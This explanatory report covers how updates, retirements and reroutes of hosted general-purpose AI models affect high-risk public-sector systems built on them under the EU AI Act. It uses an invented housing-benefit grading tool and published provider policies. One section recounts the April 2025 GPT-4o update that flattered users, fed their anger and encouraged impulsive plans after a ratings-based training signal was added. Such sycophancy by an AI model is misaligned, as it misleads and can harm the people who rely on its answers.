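# Updates to general-purpose AI models and the high-risk public-sector systems built on them

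## The parties, the rules and an example

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and respond to text with text. Training a leading model costs far more than a public authority or its typical software vendor can spend. So when a benefits office, a police force or a court buys a tool that reads documents, the tool is often a vendor's software built around someone else's model.

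The owner of the model keeps changing it. The owner releases new versions, withdraws old ones and may adjust how a version runs, so a tool built on the model can start to behave differently even though its vendor has not changed the code. Under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the vendor of a high-risk tool is still responsible for that behaviour. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". How well this arrangement works depends on what the model's owner must tell the vendor, when the vendor must check its tool again, and whether anyone would notice an unannounced change.

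### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A vendor sells a city's housing office a system that reads applications for housing benefit. The office receives 1,000 applications a month. The system grades each applicant's eligibility as likely, unlikely or unclear. A caseworker sees the grade next to the file and makes the decision. Before the sale, the vendor tested the system on old applications whose correct grades it knew, and 90% of the system's grades were correct. At that rate, the office gets about 100 wrong grades a month, which its caseworkers have to catch.

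A grade can be correct only if there is a right answer to compare it with. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the AI Act, gives the example of software that allocates scarce housing assistance. The software has to weigh efficiency against equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct. The invented system's task is easier because entitlement follows from written rules about income, rent and household, so an experienced reviewer can usually mark a grade right or wrong. "Unclear" is the right grade when the file lacks something needed for the decision, such as a payslip.

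The vendor has no model of its own. For each application, its software puts together a message containing the rules of the benefit scheme, the text of the application and an instruction to answer with one of the three grades. It sends this message, with the name of the model to use, over the internet to the model owner's servers, which usually reply within seconds. Programmers call this kind of connection an API (application programming interface). The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that largely determine its replies, stay on the owner's servers, so the vendor cannot inspect them or keep a copy.

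### Who controls what, and who can see it

The company that places the general-purpose model on the market is the model provider. The vendor in the example is the system provider, which the Act calls a "downstream provider". It builds a high-risk AI system on the model and is legally responsible for that system. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

These roles depend on what an organisation does, and a public authority can hold more than one. The Act's definition of a provider, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces, includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions a benefits tool and runs it under its own name is therefore both the system provider and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that whoever changes the intended purpose of an existing system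 so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. An office that uses a general writing assistant to grade benefit claims could therefore become a provider by accident.

Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

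The model provider controls the most. It decides which versions exist, how long each stays available, and what hardware, filters and hidden instructions each runs with. It may see incoming messages, as far as its contracts allow, but it cannot tell from them when a reply gave a real person's claim the wrong grade. The system provider controls the wording of the message, the surrounding software and the choice of model name. It sees what it sends to the model and what it gets back, but it learns what the caseworker decided, and whether an appeal later reversed the decision, only if the city reports this. The city has the files, the decisions and the appeals, but all it sees of the model is a grade on a screen.

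Sometimes a fourth company, a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The system provider's contract is then with the platform, and news from the model provider has to pass through one more company. The platform may also add its own filters, and the model provider may never see the traffic.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the result as an asymmetry in which model providers have more technical expertise and money, while system providers and deployers know the setting in which the system works. System providers depend on what the model provider tells them about the model's behaviour and limits, and model providers cannot foresee every risk that arises only once somebody builds the model into a particular product. Gardhouse and colleagues also identify an assumption underlying the Act, that a system's risks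 stay fairly stable after deployment. They think this may be workable for conventional AI but breaks down for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The housing system reads one file and returns one grade, so it is not an agent. But the assumption seems doubtful there too, because the model provider can replace the model that reads the file.

Supervision is split in the same way, with the Commission's AI Office supervising general-purpose models and national market surveillance authorities supervising most systems built on them. The amended Article 75, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the AI Office supervise both only where the same company or corporate group develops the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems for the administration of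 justice and certain systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. In the housing case, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the system. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported in the summer of 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems.

### High-risk systems and the conformity assessment

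Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. For software that is not part of a regulated product, the test is its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and four of them matter most to public authorities:

- access to essential services, which includes evaluating whether people are entitled to public benefits
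- law enforcement, for example assessing how reliable a piece of evidence is
- migration, asylum and border control, including help with examining asylum or visa applications
- the administration of justice, where a system helps a court to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case

The housing system belongs under the first. It would probably not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), though its vendor might argue that it should because a caseworker makes every decision. The article exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But a grade of eligibility is the assessment the caseworker has to make, and the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Sorting applicants by their income and household circumstances is very likely profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must still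 register the system in an EU database, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

A disclaimer would not help much either. The Commission put draft guidelines on classification out for consultation on 19 May 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk under the draft unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

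Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An independent body may have to take part for a few kinds of system, but within Annex III this currently applies only to biometric systems, according to recital 43 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The housing vendor therefore assesses its own system, and no outsider tests the 90% before the system is used on the first real applicant. As a public body, the city must separately assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

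The 90% also has a legal role. Article 15 obliges the vendor to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and to build the system so that its accuracy holds "consistently" throughout its lifecycle. The vendor measured that accuracy with one version of someone else's model. If the version changes, the declared figure describes the system as it was before the change, even if the updated system also scores 90%. Some changes, which the Act calls substantial modifications, require a new conformity assessment.

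### When the duties begin

The dates come from Article 113, which the Omnibus partly rewrote. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, which gives the amended text, with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and two transitional dates for older models and systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
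| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Annex III systems: classification, requirements, and duties of system providers and deployers (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

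As of December 2026, the model provider already has duties that the Commission can enforce, but the main duties of the housing vendor and the city are still a year away. Annex III systems were originally due to comply in August 2026. The date was pushed back because technical standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up their authorities, according to Recital 40 in the Official Journal of the European Union.

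The August 2030 deadline is better read as applying only to public-sector systems that were already on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply. It appears in Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, but requires those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 "in any case". A benefits system that first reaches the market in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and the timetable in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not limit it to older systems either.

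Recital 39 makes the exemption for old systems wider than it first appears, because the exemption covers a system's "type and model" (model meaning product line) and depends on the date of the first unit. If the housing vendor sells its system to one city in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other cities under the exemption.

That leaves two articles that matter a great deal when a model changes. Article 72 requires system providers to run post-market monitoring, the continuing collection and analysis of data on how a system performs in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Going by the wording, both have applied since 2 August 2026, because they are in Chapter IX and the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Future of Life Institute gives that date for Article 73, and A&O Shearman says in general terms that, under Article 113, whatever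 the Omnibus did not postpone applies from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also treats both articles as applicable since then, although it refers to AI in regulated products, not Annex III. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 for incident reports, but it came out two months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

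In practice the earlier date probably changes little. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in the postponed part. Article 111(2) supports this reading because it exempts systems already on the market from the whole Regulation, apart from the prohibitions, and not just from Chapter III. A housing system that went on sale in the autumn of 2026 would therefore fall outside both articles for now. The European Commission does not mention high-risk systems among the rules whose enforcement began in August 2026, and its guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date. This evidence is not conclusive, and a national authority could insist on the date as written.

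The invented vendor's obligations therefore depend heavily on when it makes its first sale. If that happens after 2 December 2027, it needs a conformity assessment beforehand and monitoring from the first day. If it happened in the autumn of 2026, the vendor may be able to wait until August 2030, provided it leaves the design largely as it is. It could lose that option if the model provider withdraws the underlying version in the meantime.

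## How a hosted model changes under its customers

Each message the housing vendor sends includes the name of a model, and the model provider decides which model that name refers to. The provider can retire a version, after which the name stops working. It can move an alias, a general name such as "latest", to a newer version. It can change the model behind a pinned version, a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that is meant always to refer to the same model. It can also make a serving change, such as running the model on other hardware or adding a filter, which leaves the trained weights unchanged but may still alter the replies.

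### Retirement of a version

A retirement starts with an announcement, called the deprecation. The version keeps working until the retirement date, after which the servers reject every request that names it. *Model deprecations*, the policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a "not found" error. If the housing vendor missed the date, its system would stop grading, and the caseworkers would have to read the files unaided until the vendor switched to another model. That would be inconvenient, but it would not give any applicant a wrong grade.

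The city can easily miss the date. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic both email customers who are using a deprecated version. The city is not their customer, so it gets no notice unless the vendor passes one on. A vendor that uses Claude through a cloud platform may not get an email either, and Anthropic tells such customers to look up their dates rather than rely on one.

Until the date arrives, the vendor can run the old version and a candidate replacement side by side, adjust its instructions to suit the new one, and switch when it is satisfied. The replacement is often a very different model. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers still on GPT-4o, which skips a whole generation. The connection may also change. Developers used to set a number called the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and many set it to zero so that the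 same input would usually get the same answer. Since the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic has rejected any request that includes this setting. A vendor that relied on it to grade identical files identically needs another method.

On Microsoft Azure, retiring a model version may not cause an error, because Microsoft automatically replaces the retired version with a newer one in standard, pay-as-you-go deployments. These customers can choose to be upgraded as soon as a new default version appears, only at retirement, or never, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Customers with reserved capacity always have to migrate manually.

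Microsoft gives an example from 31 March 2026, when it retired two versions of GPT-4o and upgraded the regional standard deployments that used them to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available as a regional standard deployment anywhere until that day, so customers could have tested it beforehand only through another kind of deployment. An authority that requires its case files to stay in one region might not have been able to use those files in such a test. For a high-risk system, "never" looks like the safest of the three settings, because the authority would notice an outage but might not notice that a new model grades differently.

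Retiring a model also makes past decisions harder to examine. If an applicant appeals in 2028 against a decision made in 2027, the vendor and the court may both be unable to rerun the same version on the same file. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but gives no date.

### An alias that moves

The model provider keeps a table that matches each alias with a model version. Changing one entry moves every customer who uses that alias to a different version. The vendor's software stays the same, and replies keep arriving in the same format.

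Google offers aliases for its Gemini models that end in "latest", and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind one. According to Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A housing vendor using that alias would have had two new models in four months. The vendor could avoid this by naming a specific version, as Google recommends for most production software.

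The best-known update of this kind was in ChatGPT, where users pick a model by a general name and OpenAI updates the model behind it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it thought this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

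The results of OpenAI's standard tests before the release and of a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

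Whether the update affected customers depended on how they accessed GPT-4o. OpenAI describes the update as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a caseworker who asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on a file that weekend might well have got an unusually agreeable one. In the API, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest was meant to follow whatever version ChatGPT was using, so software built on that alias was exposed to such updates. The dated versions of GPT-4o were separate models, so a benefits system that called gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should have behaved as before.

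### A different model behind a fixed name

Pinning a version protects a customer only as long as the model provider does not change that version. Microsoft states that the weights of a generally available version are fixed. Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". The deprecation policies of OpenAI and Anthropic cover how a version is retired but contain no promise about what stays constant until then.

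In autumn 2026 Google began redirecting requests for several stable Gemini model names to other models. These names contain no date, but Google tells production customers to use them, so they serve the same purpose as a pinned version. The table draws on Google's own notes up to October, the later notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and Google's cloud documentation for the 2.5 models' release dates.

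| Name in the request | Released | Rerouted from | Model that now replies | Notice in the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | none |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | none |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 days |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 29 days |
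| gemini-4-argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 14 days |

In July 2026 Google was still using gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name. Google may have emailed customers before 8 October, but in its release notes it announced the deprecation and the rerouting on the same day. Customers using the Gemini 2.5 models had a little more warning, although on 18 September Google had described those models as "not deprecated" and said that it would serve them until further notice, which it gave 45 days later.

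The customer's bill changes because Google charges the new model's rates. Other effects depend on the customer's software. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), a report for software developers, lists the settings that the newer models no longer accept, including the temperature. A housing vendor that had set the temperature would notice the change on the first morning because its requests would fail, but a vendor that hadn't set it might keep getting grades as usual from a model it had never tested.

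Firerun argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes obvious errors on the first day. Google's choice has some merit, because most software built on Gemini probably has no legal duty to state its accuracy, and its users would rather get a reply from a newer model than an error message. The new model may also be better at the task. But the housing vendor would probably prefer an error, because it has declared an accuracy of 90% based on tests with the old model.

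On Google's other platform, Google Cloud, a request naming a retired model typically returns an error, according to its documentation as of May 2026. The vendor can therefore sometimes avoid a reroute by buying the same model through Google Cloud. On the Gemini API, it can only read the notes, change the model name itself and test the new model before the reroute, if there is time.

These reroutes were public, but a model provider could also replace the weights behind a dated model name without telling anyone. The format of the replies need not change, so the vendor could find out only by testing their content.

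### Serving changes

A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it calculates how probable every possible choice is and then picks one. In principle the model's weights determine these probabilities, but the result also depends on how the machines carry out the calculation. A model provider can store the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and makes replies cheaper. It can also move the model to a different kind of chip or process more customers' requests together. Each of these changes can shift the probabilities slightly.

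A slight shift makes no difference to most housing applications. But if the model gives "likely" a probability of 48% and "unclear" 47% for a particular file, rounding may be enough to reverse the order and change the grade the caseworker sees. Filters and hidden instructions have cruder effects. A new filter against violent content might block an application in which a woman explains that she left home because her husband beat her.

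Customers usually see no sign of a serving change because the version name stays the same. Microsoft says its security patches to the software that runs a generally available model do not affect outputs, but this assurance covers only one reason for a serving change.

The most detailed public account of serving changes that went wrong is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025. Three separate faults had degraded Claude's replies over the previous weeks:

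- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so that a user who had asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
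- New code for choosing tokens, released at about the same time, triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for those chips. As a result, the most probable token could drop out of consideration altogether.

Anthropic had not retrained any model, and pinning a version did not protect customers. The second and third faults did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and the first affected far fewer of them. Anthropic said that the faults were bugs and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

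Anthropic took weeks to find the faults. Its tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. And because each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, the complaints did not point to one cause.

The housing vendor would have had even less chance of noticing the problem. At 0.8%, about 8 of its 1,000 monthly applications would have gone to the wrong servers, and most of those would probably have got the right grade anyway. A few extra errors among the usual 100 would not stand out. The vendor can rerun a fixed set of test cases from time to time, or run a model on its own machines if it can find a suitable one with downloadable weights. Otherwise it depends on the model provider to notice such problems.

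### What the published policies promise

The next table compares the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) publish. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies to models launched since 7 September 2026 on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to many companies' models.

| Company | Minimum notice of retirement | Minimum lifetime | What happens at the end |
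|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get only about 2 weeks | None stated | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | A tentative "not sooner than" date, about a year after release | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews; no general minimum stated for stable models | None guaranteed | Requests fail or go to another model |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | 18 months for most models, 12 for some | Standard deployments upgrade unless the customer opts out; others fail |
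| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | A "no sooner than" date for some models | Requests fail |

OpenAI appears to offer the longest notice, at six months, but it has not always kept to it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The models were generally available and not obviously specialised variants. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in its notice. OpenAI may have adopted the six-month rule only after the announcement, although GPT-5, which it deprecated in June, did get six months.

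Anthropic gives the notice it promises, but little more. In 2025 it gave just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. In that time the housing vendor would have to choose a replacement, test it on old applications, correct its instructions, test it again and tell the city. If a retirement falls in the summer, some of the people who need to approve the change will be on holiday.

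Microsoft sets a version's retirement date at launch, so customers can plan up to 18 months ahead and the 60 days' notice matters less. It refuses all requests for extensions. Customers cannot plan for the replacement until Microsoft names it, only 90 to 120 days before retirement. Microsoft says it waits because models improve quickly and an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers had to move.

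Systems with little traffic can lose access to a model version on Bedrock early. Once a version enters its notice period, an existing customer may lose access after 15 days without using it. A court tool that nobody opens during the August recess could stop working months before the official retirement date. A vendor that has moved to a new version could also lose the old one while still wanting it for comparison.

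Cloud platforms also set their own retirement dates, so the same version can end at different times on different platforms. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from regional standard deployments on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI keeps it on its own API until 14 January 2027. Only Amazon's dates apply to Claude models on Bedrock, but GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms even on Bedrock. A vendor therefore has to check the date for the version and platform it uses.

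The companies can revise all of these standard terms. Google has sometimes moved its dates in the customer's favour. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's *Vertex AI release notes* later set the shutdown on its cloud platform for 16 October 2026. A large customer may be able to negotiate firmer terms.

### How long a version lasts

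The lifetimes below run from release to retirement on the company's own service. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they start at the date in the version's name, which is usually the day of release or a few days earlier.

| Version | Released | Retirement date | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
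| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |

The lifetimes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's model versions have been getting shorter, and most versions released in 2025 last between 12 and 21 months. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model OpenAI released in March 2026, will shut down in April 2027, just over 12 months after its release. Google's model lifetimes grew at first, to about 17 months for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks before Google pointed its name to another model.

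Public contracts can outlast several model versions. Public bodies in the EU often buy IT through framework agreements, which set the terms for a series of purchases. Directive 2014/24/EU on public procurement limits these agreements to four years except in justified cases. Suppose the city signs a four-year contract in January 2028 and the vendor builds on a version released that month. If each version lasts 14 months and the vendor always moves to a newly released one, it has to replace the model in March 2029, May 2030 and July 2031. If each version lasts 18 months, it has to replace the model twice. Both counts are optimistic because the vendor needs time to test the version before the sale, so it will already be some months old by then.

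By the same arithmetic, a vendor that sold its system in the autumn of 2026 and hopes to leave the design largely unchanged until August 2030 would be on its third or fourth version by then. Anthropic, for instance, says it will not retire Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its current models, before 28 September 2027, and promises nothing after that.

### Why model providers make these changes

Capacity is the reason companies give most openly for retiring models. A large model occupies many expensive chips while it is available, even if few customers still use it. Anthropic says that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", and Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company withdrew a group of older models with declining usage in September 2025 to improve reliability and make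 it easier for developers to choose a model. OpenAI gave much the same reasons in a 2026 email to customers, which is reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum.

Model providers make many serving changes to save money. A provider that answers a huge number of requests saves a lot if each one takes a little less computing, so its engineers keep changing the code, the chips and how they distribute the work. Few customers would want to read about every such change, and most of the changes probably have no measurable effect.

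Long notice periods are hardest to defend when the change is a safety fix. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to withdraw a model faster for safety, security or compliance reasons. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, hardly anyone would have wanted OpenAI to wait six months before restoring the old version. But software that followed ChatGPT's version would have had its model changed twice within a week, first by the update and then by the repair.

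How much warning a vendor gets depends mostly on whether the model provider intended the change and thought it important. Providers normally announce intended changes such as retirements and alias moves. Google's October reroutes were also intended, but a vendor that relied on the release notes learned of them after they had happened. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but didn't announce it, because it misjudged the update's effect. Anthropic's faults were accidental, and a duty to give notice would not have helped at first, because Anthropic investigated in response to user complaints.

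## What model providers must document and disclose

The AI Act sets rules on what model providers must tell the companies that build on their models, separate from any notice providers promise in their own policies. The main rules are in Article 53, which has applied since August 2025 and appears to have been left unchanged by the July 2026 amendments. Article 53 covers documentation but does not mention notice of model changes, and whether it requires such notice is debatable.

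### The documents that Article 53 requires

Under Article 53(1)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model provider must draw up documentation of its model, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and it must enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the following items, which come from the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

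- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can become part of
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the versions of any relevant software
- the architecture and the number of parameters, which is roughly the model's size
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
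- the technical means of integrating the model, such as instructions and tools
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the model provider curated it

Annex XII does not include evaluation results, a log of changes or a retirement date. From the items it does include, the housing vendor would learn how much text the model accepts, that it returns text, and how many parameters it has. None of this would help the vendor predict whether a new version will still grade 90% of applications correctly, because two models of the same size and design can differ a lot in how well they read a tenancy agreement.

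The list is only a minimum, so the requirement about capabilities and limitations must add something to it, but it isn't clear how much. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points to the "system cards" that companies such as OpenAI publish with a new model as a way to present this kind of information. System cards usually report test results, but the tests are the company's own and are unlikely to include applications for housing benefit.

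Article 53(1)(a) requires the model provider to prepare separate technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation". Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider has to hand over this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. A national authority checking a high-risk system built on another company's model can obtain the information through the AI Office. The authority supervising the housing system could therefore see evaluation results that the vendor, which is legally responsible for the system, has no explicit right to see.

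### What the Code of Practice adds

Most large model providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out the commitments on documentation.

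Signatories record a fixed set of information about each model. They can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who each item is for. System providers should receive their items without having to ask, while authorities receive theirs on request. The table shows some of the items.

| Item in the form | For system providers | For authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and its public versions | Yes | Yes |
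| Evidence of authenticity | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | As a range | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Software needed to use the model | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | No | Yes |
| Computation and energy used in training | No | Yes |

For a model that customers download, the evidence of authenticity can be a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the form accepts the web address of the service. That address can stay the same when the provider replaces the model, so it would not reveal the replacement even to the authorities.

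The form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) requires them in the documentation for authorities. The Code's separate chapter on safety and security covers the further documentation that Annex XI requires for the most advanced models.

Signatories commit to updating the documentation when its information changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model", but the Code sets no deadline. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* interprets the Code as requiring documentation for each model version. This interpretation is probably stricter than the Code's wording, because signatories list on the form the names of all the public versions that the documentation covers. A single document could therefore describe several versions that grade the same application differently.

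Signatories must keep earlier editions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. If someone appeals an old decision, the description of the model from that time should therefore still exist, even if nobody can run the model any more. But signatories promise system providers only the current edition, so the housing vendor should save every edition it receives.

A system provider can also ask a signatory for additional information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. Before selling to the city, the housing vendor could ask, for example, how the model performs on documents in the local language. Such requests are less useful after an unannounced change, because the vendor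 has to suspect a change before it can ask about one, and the housing office receives about 460 applications in the 14 days that an answer can take.

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include the five companies whose retirement policies appear in the previous section (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that its documentation is adequate. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025), and it is not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it either.

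### When an updated model is still the same model

Providers must write new documentation for a new model, but for an updated version of an existing model they only need to update the existing documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission distinguishes the two. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

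The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. If the model provider develops the model further, before or after release, it is still the same model. Further development includes more training and probably also storing the weights with fewer digits.

The definition covers updates that change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which involved a new training signal, would count as a new version of the same model. Article 53 did not yet apply, but even if it had, the update might not have appeared in the documentation that system providers receive. The form reserves information about the training process for authorities, and OpenAI could not have listed the sycophancy as a limitation because it had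 not yet noticed it.

A different test applies when a company other than the original provider modifies a model. As a rule of thumb, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this threshold applies only to downstream companies, so the original provider's later work on its model never creates a new one.

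The computation used to update a model is a rough guide to how much the model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a lawyers' commentary, describes institutions that trained existing models further on fairly small datasets. They used far less than a third of the original computation, but the models' capabilities soon changed materially. A provider's small update to its own model could presumably have the same effect.

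Version names do not show whether a model is new in this sense. When Google rerouted gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, customers could not tell from the names whether the two came from the same pre-training run. The documentation might offer a clue, since Google presumably regards them as the same model if it lists both names in one document.

The broad definition also delays the duties for some new versions. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. If a company releases a version in 2026 based on a model already on sale in 2024, the later date would seem to apply to that version too. Some older models will be retired before they have to comply. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, almost seven months before the deadline.

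### How the rules apply to the four kinds of change

The next table covers models that first went on the market after 2 August 2025 and whose providers have signed the Code. Neither Article 53 nor the Code addresses these cases specifically, so the entries are interpretations of the general wording.

| Change | Documentation due | By when | Express duty to give advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a version | An update to the list of public versions | No deadline stated | None |
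| Alias moves to a newer version | Full documentation if the newer version is a new model, otherwise an update | For a new model, when it goes on the market; for an update, no deadline stated | None |
| Different model behind a fixed name | As for an alias, plus a correction if the documentation still links the name to the old model | As for an alias | None |
| Serving change | Usually none, unless it affects a documented item such as the maximum input size | No deadline stated | None |

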